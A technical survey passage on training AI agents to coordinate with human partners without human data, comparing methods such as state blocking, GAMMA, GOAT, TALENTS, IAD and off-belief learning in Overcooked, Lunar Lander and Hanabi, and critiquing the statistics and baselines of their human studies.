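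A comparison with BCP would need to cover both new kitchens and those where researchers have recorded human play, because a clone is of little use outside the kitchen it was fitted to. Human data might raise scores in a recorded kitchen but be useless to a robot that enters a new home every day. CECP also has a weakness, because somebody must write a program that generates tasks like the ones the agent will meet. That is easy when every kitchen consists of a few kinds of object on a small grid, but it would be much harder for real homes. The program's author could also leave out something important, as the designer of a partner population can.

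### Blocking states in a familiar kitchen

CEC and CECP need a program that can rearrange the game. The method in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* gets some of the same variety without changing the game at all. It picks a state, meaning a particular situation in the game, and penalizes a training partner for coming close to it. If R is the normal reward, a partner that moves to state s' earns

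R − α·1/(‖s' − s̃‖ + ε),

where s̃ is the blocked state, ‖s' − s̃‖ is the distance between the two, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partner still wants to deliver soup, but it has to find another way of doing so, as if someone had put an obstacle in its usual path. (The method can also block several states at once, in which case the penalties add up.)

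One network plays all these partners. It receives the blocked states as an input and learns by self-play how to work around them. The main agent trains for the normal reward, sometimes with a copy of itself and sometimes with one of the obstructed partners. It doesn't receive the blocked states as an input, so it has to respond to the partner's behavior.

Blocking the wrong state could make a partner useless, as when a cook can't go near the plates and so can't serve anything. The method estimates ΔV, the amount by which each block lowers the partner's expected return, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). Training starts with β at 0, which makes all states equally likely to be blocked, and raises it to 1, which makes harmful blocks rarer.

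In Counter Circuit, agents from separate training runs averaged 168 points together. The average fell to 119 without the estimate of harm, and to 38, the same as E3T, without the obstructed partners. This makes sense because, without those partners, the method has little beyond what it borrows from E3T, which is random actions and a prediction of the partner's next move. The obstructed partners therefore account for most of the improvement over E3T in this test.

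The researchers then asked 40 people to play 35 one-minute games each, one with each of seven types of agent on all five layouts. They hid each agent's identity and balanced the order. The state-blocking agent scored highest on every layout and had the fewest collisions per delivery.

The study may have used weaker baselines than it could have. Its FCP population contained checkpoints from one third and two thirds of the way through training and from the end, but none of the untrained partners that the original FCP used. The researchers also tuned α and the number of blocked states separately for each layout. The other agents in the study were self-play, FCP, MEP, E3T, CEC and GAMMA, Liang and colleagues' generative method. The study's description of GAMMA mentions no human recordings, and there was no BCP agent. Like the CECP study, it ranks ways of producing variety without testing any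 of them against human data.

### Partners with human limits

State blocking makes a partner's path less convenient, but the partner still reacts instantly and notices everything. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) restricts what a partner can see and how fast it can act, using published measurements of people. These partners pursue the same reward as everyone else. The idea is that much human clumsiness comes from people doing their best with slow reactions and imperfect perception, so an agent with the same limits should be clumsy in similar ways.

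The game is a version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The game runs at 50 frames a second. Each artificial partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect, and it must wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before starting another action. These delays vary during play, with occasional longer lapses. Each action lasts at least 80 milliseconds, about the shortest time a person can press a button.

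The limits on perception follow Weber's law, under which the smallest change a person can notice is a fixed fraction of the quantity that changes. The fractions range from 7% to 11% for speed and from 4.5% to 8% for angle. If a partner's fraction for speed is 10% and it last registered a speed of 1, it won't notice a change until the speed rises above 1.1 or falls below 0.9. Simmons and colleagues raise the threshold at low speeds because the law would otherwise give the partner superhuman eyesight just before landing. The population's variety comes from giving each of the 45 partners its own average delays and fractions.

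To test whether the limits make agents play more like people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people from their department and their colleagues play the game alone. They compared these games with those of 45 limited and 45 unlimited agents on 22 features. On a measure of the distance between two groups, people were 4.12 from the limited agents and 7.41 from the unlimited ones. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average. The limited agents were closer to people, but still easy to tell apart from them. The table gives averages for four of the features.

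| Feature of solo play | People | Limited agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Share of time using neither control | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

The limits mostly fixed the agents' frantic key-tapping, which no person could keep up, but did less to make the agents decide when to act as people do. People left the controls alone more than the limited agents did and took about twice as long to correct a tilt. They also differed far more from one another in how long they fired the main engine (a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds, compared with 49 for the limited agents). Physiology therefore explains only part of how people play even this simple game.

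Simmons and colleagues next trained agents to control the main engine while a limited partner handled the side thrusters. They then tested these agents with several kinds of new artificial partners. With partners that none of the agents had trained with, they did about as well as agents trained by FCP or PBT, differing by 4 or 5 points on average returns of roughly 250. Training with limited partners may help more when the new partners are people, who really do have delays.

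As of October 2026, Simmons and colleagues had not yet run their study with people. They plan to have 100 participants play 20 games with each of four types of agent: agents trained with limited partners, FCP, PBT and joint training of both players. Participants will also play 20 games alone before and after. The study will also test how well cross-play scores predict results with people. None of the four types learns from recordings of people playing the game, so the study will not show whether training with limited partners works better than BCP.

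### Whether published physiology is human data

It isn't obvious that this method is human-free, because the limits come from experiments on people. Training uses no recordings of people playing Lunar Lander and no model that learns to copy human actions, so in that sense the method is as human-free as FCP. But the published ranges summarize recorded human behavior, and they determine which partners the agent trains with. That resembles using human games to guide partner sampling, which makes a method human-anchored.

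The more useful distinction is between data about people in general and data about people doing this task. Reaction times are free to look up and, unlike recordings of one kitchen, apply to any game that runs in real time. The method therefore counts as human-free for someone who wants to avoid collecting recordings. It would no longer count if a designer adjusted the delays until the partners matched the 20 people in the pilot, because recordings of the task would then shape the training partners.

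If agents trained with limited partners worked better with people than FCP agents do, the result would bear on the dispute between Carroll et al. and Strouse et al. by supporting the view that recordings of the task are unnecessary. It would also count against the view that diversity alone is enough, since the partners would have helped by resembling people. A control group with equally varied but unrealistic limits, such as delays three times as long, would help to show whether the limits need to match those of people.

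Published physiological data may also not represent all players. The combined delay of 140 to 190 milliseconds before an action takes effect may be too short for many older players. A designer can correct this by widening the range, which is much easier than recording a new group of people. But an agent can't learn from reaction times which way people will walk around a counter or which of two goals they will choose.

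## Combining synthetic partners with a little human data

A few recorded human games can show which way people tend to walk around a counter, but they are usually too few to train a clone that plays well. Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, therefore learns a range of possible partners from artificial players and can use human games to choose among them. It also works without human games, so comparing the two versions gives some idea of what a little human data adds to a synthetic population.

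### How GAMMA generates partners

A population of separate networks can cover only a limited number of ways of playing. Suppose partners differ in ten habits, each with two versions, such as which way they go around a counter. There are 1,024 combinations, so 32 agents trained from different seeds can cover at most about 3% of them. A model that learned the ten habits separately could produce every combination, including ones it had never seen.

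GAMMA's model is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder reads the record of a game, τ, and describes a player's behavior with a short list of numbers, z. More exactly, it gives a distribution of likely values, q(z | τ). The decoder receives z and the game so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximizes

E_{z∼q(z|τ)}[Σ_t log p(a_t | z, τ_{0..t−1})] − β·KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)),

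averaged over the recorded games. The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the player's actions, as in behavior cloning. The second term is a penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centered on zero in every dimension. If the encoder's distribution has the standard width but its center is a distance d from zero, the divergence is d²/2. Placing a game one unit from zero therefore costs 0.5, and placing it three units away costs 4.5.

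Without the penalty, the encoder could give every game its own isolated spot. The decoder would learn how to play only at those spots, and a randomly drawn z would usually land between them. If the penalty's weight β were too large, the encoder would put all the games in the same place, and the decoder would behave much like a clone of the average player.

To create a partner, GAMMA draws z from the standard normal distribution, and the decoder generates the partner's actions from it. The main agent trains with these partners instead of a fixed list of networks. Because z stays the same for the whole game, one value can represent a player who only cooks and another a player who only delivers, two styles that a single clone can't represent separately.

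Artificial players can supply as many examples as such a model needs. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* fitted a VAE of the same kind to 100,000 games between MEP partners. The model described each player with 16 numbers. A VAE fitted only to Liang and colleagues' 38 human games would have had very little to learn from.

### Strategies missing from the population

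A generative model can blend or recombine the strategies in its training games, but it has no examples of any others. The same researchers demonstrated this with a game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the reward in that cell. They fitted a VAE to four policies for this game. The model encoded only those four, and it moved among them as the researchers varied z.

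This limit explains why GAMMA couldn't make up for the missing tomato cooks in CoMeDi's population on Multi-strategy Counter. Drawing more partners from that model would only have produced more onion cooks.

Human games would only partly solve this problem. An encoder trained without any tomato soups can only represent a human tomato cook using features it learned from onion cooks. Sampling more partners from that region would still produce onion cooks, unless further training on the human games taught the decoder to use tomatoes.

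### Choosing partners with the help of human games

Liang and colleagues add human data through a method they call human-adaptive sampling. They start with a VAE already fitted to synthetic games, whose encoder maps each human game to a position in the space of z values. GAMMA then centers its sampling distribution on those positions instead of on zero, and fine-tunes the decoder on the human games so that the generated partners act more like people. The main agent trains with partners drawn from the new distribution.

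A one-dimensional example shows the effect of moving the center. Suppose the human games are centered on 1.5. A standard normal distribution produces a value between 1 and 2 in about 14% of draws. Moving its center to 1.5 without changing its width raises this to 38%. The agent still meets partners unlike the recorded people, but less often.

Finding this center takes much less data than cloning does, because the center is only one number per dimension, or 16 numbers in a model of the size described above, while a clone has to learn what to do in every situation. If the games are independent, averaging 11 of them gives a rough estimate of the center, with a standard error of about 30% of the spread between games. Averaging 38 reduces the standard error to about 16%.

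The center of the distribution can represent people poorly if they fall into separate groups. If half go clockwise around a ring and half go counterclockwise, their average z lies between the two groups, where the model might generate cooks who keep changing direction. The distribution has some width, so sampling from it would still produce partners from both groups, but a distribution with two centers would represent these people better.

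Fine-tuning is riskier because it changes a large network using only a few games. The network can memorize those games, and then many values of z may produce the same few behaviors, so the agent loses the variety that the synthetic partners were supposed to provide. In the early experiments that went badly on Multi-strategy Counter, Liang and colleagues had fine-tuned both the encoder and the decoder. Fine-tuning only the decoder leaves the encoder's description of partner types intact, although the decoder can still memorize the games.

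### The study with 80 people

Liang and colleagues tested nine types of agent with 80 people on two layouts. On Counter Circuit, MEP averaged 76.2 points and BCP averaged 53.5. BCP did better on Multi-strategy Counter, averaging 85.3 points to MEP's 64.0. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that human data works better than simulated data, especially in more complex kitchens, contrary to what Strouse and colleagues found in 2021.

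The Counter Circuit result doesn't support that reading. As in 2021, an agent trained without human recordings beat BCP, this time by 22.7 points, slightly more than the value of one soup. The case for a reversal therefore depends on Multi-strategy Counter, where the results of two other agents complicate it.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score with people on Multi-strategy Counter |
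|---|---|---|
| MEP | No | 64.0 |
| BCP | Yes | 85.3 |
| MEP with GAMMA | No | 88.3 |
| GAMMA with human-adaptive sampling | Yes | 93.1 |

MEP with GAMMA did about as well as BCP without using any human recordings. GAMMA's generative model learned from an MEP population, so that population probably contained much of the variety the agent needed. MEP's low score therefore can't be due only to a lack of human data, and seems to have come largely from training directly with the population's members. The study shows that BCP can beat one method that uses no human data in a kitchen with two recipes, but not that human data beats synthetic data there.

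BCP's score is still impressive for so little data, because it came within 3 points of an agent trained with a generative model of a synthetic population. But a similar number of recordings produced a much weaker agent on Counter Circuit, so a small human dataset doesn't reliably make BCP competitive.

The mixed agent, which used human-adaptive sampling, had the highest score of the four. It beat BCP by 7.8 points, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.426). It beat MEP with GAMMA by only 4.8 points, or about a quarter of a soup. By comparison, adding GAMMA to MEP without any human data raised the score by 24.3 points.

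The p-value for the mixed agent's 7.8-point lead over BCP can be used to estimate how uncertain its 4.8-point lead over MEP plus GAMMA is. A common correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. If the mixed agent was compared with its eight rivals in this way, the uncorrected p-value was about 0.053. In a two-sided test, that puts the 7.8-point lead at about 1.9 standard errors, so one standard error is about 4 points. If the comparison with MEP plus GAMMA was equally precise, the 4.8-point lead is about 1.2 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +13 points. These estimates depend on the assumed correction, and Liang and colleagues don't report them. With fewer comparisons, the estimated standard error would be larger and the lead even less certain.

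The results on this layout are therefore compatible with human games adding more than half a soup per game, or nothing. A larger study could train the same generative model with 0, 10, 20 and 40 human games and test all four agents with people. It would show whether human data helps and how quickly the benefit levels off.

### Human data in three later methods

Later researchers have mostly tried to make better use of synthetic partners instead of adding human games. GOAT, from *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, searches a generative model for partners that the agent handles badly. TALENTS, from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, tries to identify the partner's type during play. Intrinsic Action Disentanglement (IAD), from *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*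 (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), trains an agent to develop several distinct skills. None of the three uses recorded human play in training.

| Method | Source of training partners | Use of recorded human play | People in the study | Other agents tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | VAE fitted to MEP games | Test proxy only | 40 | BCP, FCP, CoMeDi, MEP, MEP with GAMMA |
| TALENTS | VAE fitted to games by agents with added rewards for chosen events | None | 119 | GAMMA, best response to the same population |
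| IAD | 16 self-play agents | Test proxy only | 24 | HiPT, an earlier method that also trains skills |

Of the three, only GOAT's human study included an agent trained on human data. In the TALENTS study, GAMMA used the same synthetic games as TALENTS, so it was the version trained without human data. None of the studies included the version of GAMMA with human-adaptive sampling.

### Searching for difficult partners

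GAMMA draws partners at random, so an agent spends much of its training with partners that it already plays well with. GOAT adds an adversary, a small network that takes a randomly drawn z and changes it to make the partner harder to work with. The decoder turns the new z into a partner, which plays one game with a copy of itself and another with the agent. If π_P is the partner's policy and π_C is the agent's, the adversary learns to maximize

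Regret = V(π_P, π_P) − V(π_P, π_C),

while the agent learns to reduce it by scoring more with the partner. The VAE stays frozen, so the adversary can't teach partners to sabotage the game.

Suppose one partner earns 100 points with its own copy and 40 with the agent. Its regret is 60, so the agent has something to learn from it. A partner that stands in a corner and earns nothing with anyone has a regret of zero, but an adversary trained only to lower the agent's score would choose it. The researchers tested such an adversary on Multi-strategy Counter, and it did concentrate on partners of this kind. The resulting agent scored lower with a human proxy than GOAT did. GOAT's adversary instead moved from one region of z to another during training, presumably because the agent learned to cope with each kind of partner in turn.

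However, a partner can sometimes score higher with another agent than with its own copy. A cook who fills pots but never delivers soup scores nothing with a copy, but could score well with an agent that delivers. Its regret would be zero or negative, so GOAT's adversary isn't rewarded for choosing it, even though some people may play this way.

In the human study, each person played six games, one with each type of agent. On Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored significantly higher than all five other agents, and its average score was 38% above the previous best. On Counter Circuit, it scored significantly higher than BCP, FCP and CoMeDi, but not MEP or MEP with GAMMA. The researchers think the best agents were close to the highest possible score on that layout.

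An agent trained without human data has therefore beaten BCP on the same layout that Liang and colleagues used to argue for human data. This is further evidence against their broader reading, although the reported p-values exaggerate its strength. The p-value for the comparison with CoMeDi on Multi-strategy Counter is 9.5 × 10^−181. With 40 people who each played once with each agent, an ordinary t-test could give such a value only if the difference in averages were more than a thousand times its standard error. The tests probably treated units smaller than a whole game, such as single time steps, as separate data points, even though they aren't independent.

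GOAT could also use human data. The adversary could start its search in the region where the encoder places human games, and a penalty could keep it from moving too far from there. The agent would then practice with partners that are hard to coordinate with but similar to people. The researchers suggest adding human feedback to training in future work, but they don't test any combination of this kind.

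### Recognizing the partner during play

An agent trained with many types of partner still has to work out which type it is playing with. TALENTS fits a VAE to synthetic games and clusters the values of its latent variable z, with each cluster representing one type of partner. During training, the agent receives the label of its partner's cluster, so it can learn a different response to each type.

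With a new partner, the agent has to infer the label. At each step, the decoder predicts the partner's next action once for every cluster, and the agent gives more weight to clusters that predicted well. Write w_c for the weight on cluster c and p_c for the probability that this cluster gave to the action the partner took. The agent multiplies w_c by p_c^η, where η controls how fast it learns, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then moves all of them part of the way back toward equality:

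w_c ← (1 − α)·w_c + α/K,

where K is the number of clusters. TALENTS uses α = 0.4, so with four clusters, for example, no weight can fall below 0.1. This lets the agent change its mind quickly if the partner changes strategy. To test this, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the last step stayed attached to its first guess and scored less in the second half.

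The researchers claim that, with a new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest type it knows. The mathematical result behind this claim limits errors in predicting the partner's actions but doesn't guarantee a score. The closest known type might predict most of a person's movements but miss the one choice that matters, such as whether to deliver the soup.

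People played a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. Each person played a four-minute game with each of three agents on one of three layouts. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA trained without human data and the plain best response (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003 for the overall effect of agent type). People also trusted TALENTS more than the plain best response and found its teamwork more fluent.

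*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also reports a TALENTS study with 119 people. Its test statistics are identical to those in the longer paper, so the two appear to describe the same experiment, which should count only once as evidence. They differ on the training population, though. Li and colleagues describe populations of 12 agents with three checkpoints each, while the longer paper reports that the base population for the human experiment was 24 agents with different event rewards.

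TALENTS's win over GAMMA doesn't show that it would beat an agent trained with human data. In the longer paper's simulations, GAMMA trained without human data sometimes did worse than a plain best response to the same population its model had learned from. With the 24 event-reward agents, GAMMA scored 388 on the Ring layout, while the plain best response scored 640 and TALENTS 648. On Forced Coordination, the plain best response scored 79, TALENTS 57 and GAMMA 48. In a preliminary comparison averaged over several layouts, E3T scored 549 and GAMMA 374, but E3T wasn't included in the human study.

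The researchers suspect that generated partners are less useful on Forced Coordination because many of them are unskilled. An agent with an incompetent partner earns almost nothing there, so it learns little. TALENTS makes this worse by choosing difficult partners more often. The agent could also do poorly with human beginners, since it can't make up for their mistakes if it hasn't mastered its own part of the job.

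The researchers acknowledge that TALENTS could learn its clusters from human games or from a mixture of human and synthetic games. They left human data out to see how well the agent could work with people without it. They also note that TALENTS can generalize only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data. A few recorded human games might help here, because any that no cluster predicted well would show which kinds of partner were missing.

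### Giving the agent distinct skills

IAD changes how the agent responds to its partners. A high-level policy chooses among six skills (five in Forced Coordination), and a low-level policy carries out the chosen skill until the agent decides to stop it. If the agent learned only from the reward for delivering soup, all the skills might come to do the same thing. IAD therefore adds a bonus,

KL(π(a | s, k) ‖ π(a | s)),

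where k is the chosen skill and π(a | s) is the agent's average policy over all skills, weighted by how likely it is to choose each one. Suppose two skills are equally likely. If one always moves left and the other always moves right, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. If both move left, it is zero. Ahmad and colleagues gradually reduce the weight of the bonus during training from 1 to 0.05, so the agent eventually learns mainly from the game's normal reward.

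They recruited 30 people on Mechanical Turk and asked each to play one session with IAD and one with HiPT, in random order. The 24 people who completed both scored higher with IAD on every layout. The percentages in the table are calculated from the reported averages.

| Layout | HiPT | IAD | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 46% |
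| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 58% |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 75% |

Ahmad and colleagues report an improvement of 22% to 47%, which doesn't match these averages. They also don't report a significance test for the human scores or how much those scores varied between people. On Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, the difference is less than one soup.

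HiPT was probably not the strongest available baseline. With the human proxy, FCP outscored HiPT on all five layouts. IAD still beat FCP in those tests, but by only about 5 points on both Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. Testing FCP with people would have shown more clearly how much IAD improves on earlier human-free methods, and adding BCP would have shown whether distinct skills can make up for a lack of human data.

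In a separate demonstration on Coordination Ring, people moved clockwise or counterclockwise, and IAD used different skills in response. An agent that can see which way its partner is going and follow along has less need for recordings showing which direction is more common.

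## Conventions that cannot be derived from the rules

An agent can follow its partner's lead only after it has seen what the partner does. Suppose a game has two signals, A and B, that work equally well, and 90% of people always use A. A pair plays ten rounds and scores a point in each round where both players use the same signal. An agent trained without human data has no reason to prefer either signal, so it matches its partner half the time in round one. It then copies the partner and scores in every later round, for an average of 9.5 points. An agent trained on recordings of people playing opens with A, then also copies its partner, and averages 9.9.

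If a mismatch in round one ends the game with zero points, the same two agents average 5 and 9. Knowing which signal people use adds 4 points when the agent can't recover from a mistake, compared with 0.4 when it can. Human data therefore matters most when a mistake loses many points and there is no time to adapt. An agent can't learn which signal to open with from training partners that split evenly between A and B, as with the two agents that must pass each other.

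A single convention takes very little data to learn. An agent that copied the signal of one recorded player would match a new partner 82% of the time, and one that followed the majority of three recorded players would match 88%. The difficulty grows with the number of conventions. If a game used ten independent conventions and ended at any mismatch, an agent that guessed would complete one game in 1,024, while one that knew the common version of each convention would complete 35%.

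### What a hint means in Hanabi

Hanabi has many conventions and punishes mistakes heavily. Its 50 cards come in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. The team builds one stack per color in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a number and points out all the partner's cards that have it. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a played card doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and under the rules most researchers use, a team that loses all three scores zero.

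Eight hint tokens aren't enough to describe every card, so players make hints mean more than they literally say. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pair who agree to name a card's color only if the card is playable. "Green" then also means "play this". A pair could use numbers just as well. Agents that had learned to use number hints averaged 22.81 points with a partner that did the same, but only 4.05 with one that used color hints.

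Teams of identical programs have nearly solved the game. One search method averages 24.61 points, according to Dizdarević and colleagues, and *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports a new best result for every team size from two to five. These scores don't measure how well a program would play with an unfamiliar partner.

For every card played, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the share of plays that actually failed. In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. After excluding the copies that the player can see elsewhere,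 eight cards remain possible and three of them fit, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8.

In 425 games on hanab.live, the gap for people playing with people was 26.2 percentage points. In simulated games between rule-based programs, it was −0.6. A positive gap indicates that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content, but it doesn't measure how much information or prove that the player used it. Nor does it prove that two players share a convention, because a partner who tends to point out playable cards also produces a positive gap.

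### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning (OBL) is human-free, but it doesn't depend on varied partners as FCP does. It tries to stop arbitrary conventions from forming in the first place. Training starts from a fixed policy π₀ that acts at random. The agent then learns a policy π₁ that is optimal on the assumption that π₀ took all past actions and π₁ will take all future ones. The value of action a is

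Q(a | h) = E_{s∼B₀(h)}[R(s, a) + V(s')],

where h is everything the player has seen so far and s is the full situation, including the hidden cards. B₀(h) gives the probability of each possible s if π₀ had taken the past actions, R is the immediate reward, and V(s') is the expected reward from the next situation onward if everyone follows π₁. The agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where a small T makes it almost always choose the best one.

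Suppose a player holds a green card that has a 30% chance of being playable. If the partner names colors only for playable cards, a green hint raises the chance to 100%. An OBL agent instead interprets the hint as if it came from a random partner, who would give it equally often whether or not the card was playable. The agent therefore learns only that the card is green and still puts the chance at 30%. To keep the agent from learning conventions, the training program draws new hidden cards from B₀ before calculating what each action earns.

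Hu and colleagues prove that, in games where players take turns, off-belief learning (OBL) produces exactly one policy for a given starting policy π₀ and temperature T. Agents from separate training runs should therefore be able to coordinate with each other. But if both players must choose a signal simultaneously, OBL works just like self-play and can settle on either signal.

A small game illustrates off-belief learning (OBL). Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet himself. Either player can also quit for a small reward. Self-play agents use the bulb, but a lit bulb means "dog" in some training runs and "cat" in others, so agents paired from different runs score 10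 about half the time and −10 otherwise. OBL agents remove the barrier and always score 5.

This game also illustrates the value of human data. If a share p of people took a lit bulb to mean "dog" and everyone else took it to mean "cat", using it for "dog" would earn 20p − 10 points on average. OBL's cautious solution, removing the barrier, earns 5 points, so the bulb is better when p exceeds 75%. If p were 90%, the bulb would earn 8 points, or 3 more than removing the barrier. An agent without human data can't know p, so it is reasonable for it to remove the barrier and take the certain 5 points.

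OBL can bring back some conventions in a controlled way. A level 2 agent is trained the same way but with the level 1 policy as π₀, so it assumes its partner's past actions were sensible. If a level 1 partner hints at a green card three times as often when it is playable, a level 2 agent raises the 30% chance in the earlier example to 56%. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The cloned human learned from games on an online board-game site, and Other-Play is an earlier method that uses no human data and prevents conventions based on arbitrary labels, such as which color is which.

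| Training method | With its own copy | With agents from other runs | With a cloned human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

An agent that infers nothing from its partner's choices can therefore score almost 21 points when paired with a copy of itself. Most of the gain from interpreting the partner comes at level 2, both with copies and with the clone.

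A human partner may still misread an agent that uses no conventions. Fukushima and colleagues reanalyzed games between people and three AI agents. Two of the agents chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, and the third, called Outer, did not. Based on literal information alone, the cards people played had an average 38% to 41% chance of failing with each agent. With Outer, 34.4% of their plays failed, compared with 14.4% with the agent they did best with. Two participants supplied over half of the plays, but the difference between Outer and the others also appeared among people who had played with more than one agent. People may have read intentions into Outer's hints that weren't there.

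### Human conventions that off-belief learning misses

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares people with five levels of OBL. The convention gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, still below the 26.2 for people. The paper then divides the plays into 21 types of situation by what the player knew about the card and what the partner had just done.

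In situations where people and agents appeared to share conventions, their gaps differed by an average of 15.9 points at level 1 and 4.1 at level 2. Level 5 wasn't significantly closer to people than level 2. This suggests that an agent can work out a good part of what people mean by assuming that its partner gives sensible hints. Some of the similarity comes from selection, because Fukushima and Puphal left out the 11 types of situation in which the human gap was larger than the agents' at every level.

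The agents fell furthest short on hints that touch one card but signal the partner to play a different one. After a color hint of this kind, people's gap was 61.3 points and the level 5 agent's was 13.7. Color and number hints of this kind together preceded about 4% of people's plays and 0.5% of the agent's. Players on the site learn such techniques from the published H-group conventions. An agent that never sees their games or guides has little chance of developing the same conventions.

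These plays are rare, so an agent that misses their meaning may lose few points on average. The loss would be greater when the agent plays the card that the hint touched and loses a life.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

A cloned human can serve as a prior on the agent's own policy as well as a training partner. This is how Dizdarević and colleagues improved the clones in their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. They gave a new policy π the clone's weights and continued training it by self-play, minimizing

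L = (1 − λ)·L_IPPO + λ·KL(π_clone(· | h) ‖ π(· | h)).

L_IPPO is the loss for independent PPO, in which each player learns from its own view of the game. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the clone, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The policy can develop any convention when λ is 0 and only imitates the clone when λ is 1.

Suppose the clone uses signal A with probability 0.9 and signal B with probability 0.1. The KL penalty is 0 if the policy does the same, 0.37 if it uses each signal half the time, and 1.76 if it reverses the proportions. When A and B earn the same reward, only the penalty influences the choice, and it favors the signal people use. When another action earns much more, the reward can outweigh the penalty, so the policy can correct people's mistakes and still keep their conventions.

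The penalty has to remain in place during training. Without it, policies that started from the clone's weights became weak, incompatible with people, or both.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, had used a related method with about 240,000 Hanabi games from the site Board Game Arena. They used search to turn a clone into partners of several skill levels, and trained an agent as a best response to them. When choosing an action during training, the agent maximizes

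Q(a) + λ·log π_clone(a),

with λ = 0.1. If the clone prefers A to B by 0.9 to 0.1, the second term favors A by 0.22. The agent therefore uses A unless it expects B to earn at least 0.22 points more. During play, another search helps it avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

Fifty-six people of varied skill each played with this agent, a BCP agent and a human expert they didn't know. They averaged 17.18 points with this agent, 16.73 with the BCP agent and 14.54 with the expert. The difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error, so most of the benefit may come from the large amount of human data rather than from the penalty and the search.

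The 14 testers who called themselves experts had quite different results, averaging 23.14 points with another expert, 19.29 with the new agent and 16.93 with BCP. These averages are uncertain because there were only 14 experts. Experts learn a few well-known sets of conventions from forums and discussion groups, and they tend to play on sites other than Board Game Arena. Data from 240,000 human games can still leave out the conventions used by the person an agent meets.

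The study included no agent trained without human data. Hu and colleagues considered the comparison unfair because such agents had scored about 16 points with a model that imitates human play, while their own agents scored about 23. But their agents were tested with the same models they had trained with, whereas the agents trained without human data had never played with the imitation model before. The 7-point difference therefore exaggerates the value of human data.

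### The 2025 challenge

In the challenge by Dizdarević and colleagues, every agent plays with the same human proxies. Entrants may train on 1,858 public two-player games and 1,221 public three-player games, but not on the full collection of games used to build the proxies. Most agents on the first leaderboard played 1,000 games, but the language model DeepSeek-R1 played only 100. FCP trained with 144 partners, four checkpoints from each of 36 self-play agents.

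| Agent | Human data | Average score, two players | Average score, three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| BCP | Public games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| FCP | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Self-play with KL penalty | Public games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions in writing | Text | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone without further training | Public games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
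| BCP with the full collection | All games | 22.59 | 18.80 |

With two players and limited human data, OBL, which uses neither human data nor diverse synthetic partners, beat BCP by 1.6 points. FCP, which does rely on synthetic diversity, scored 5.4 points below BCP, although it had beaten BCP in Overcooked. This suggests that 36 self-play agents cover too few of the meanings a hint can have. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Dizdarević and colleagues used an OBL agent already trained in the 2021 work but trained FCP themselves, and only once.

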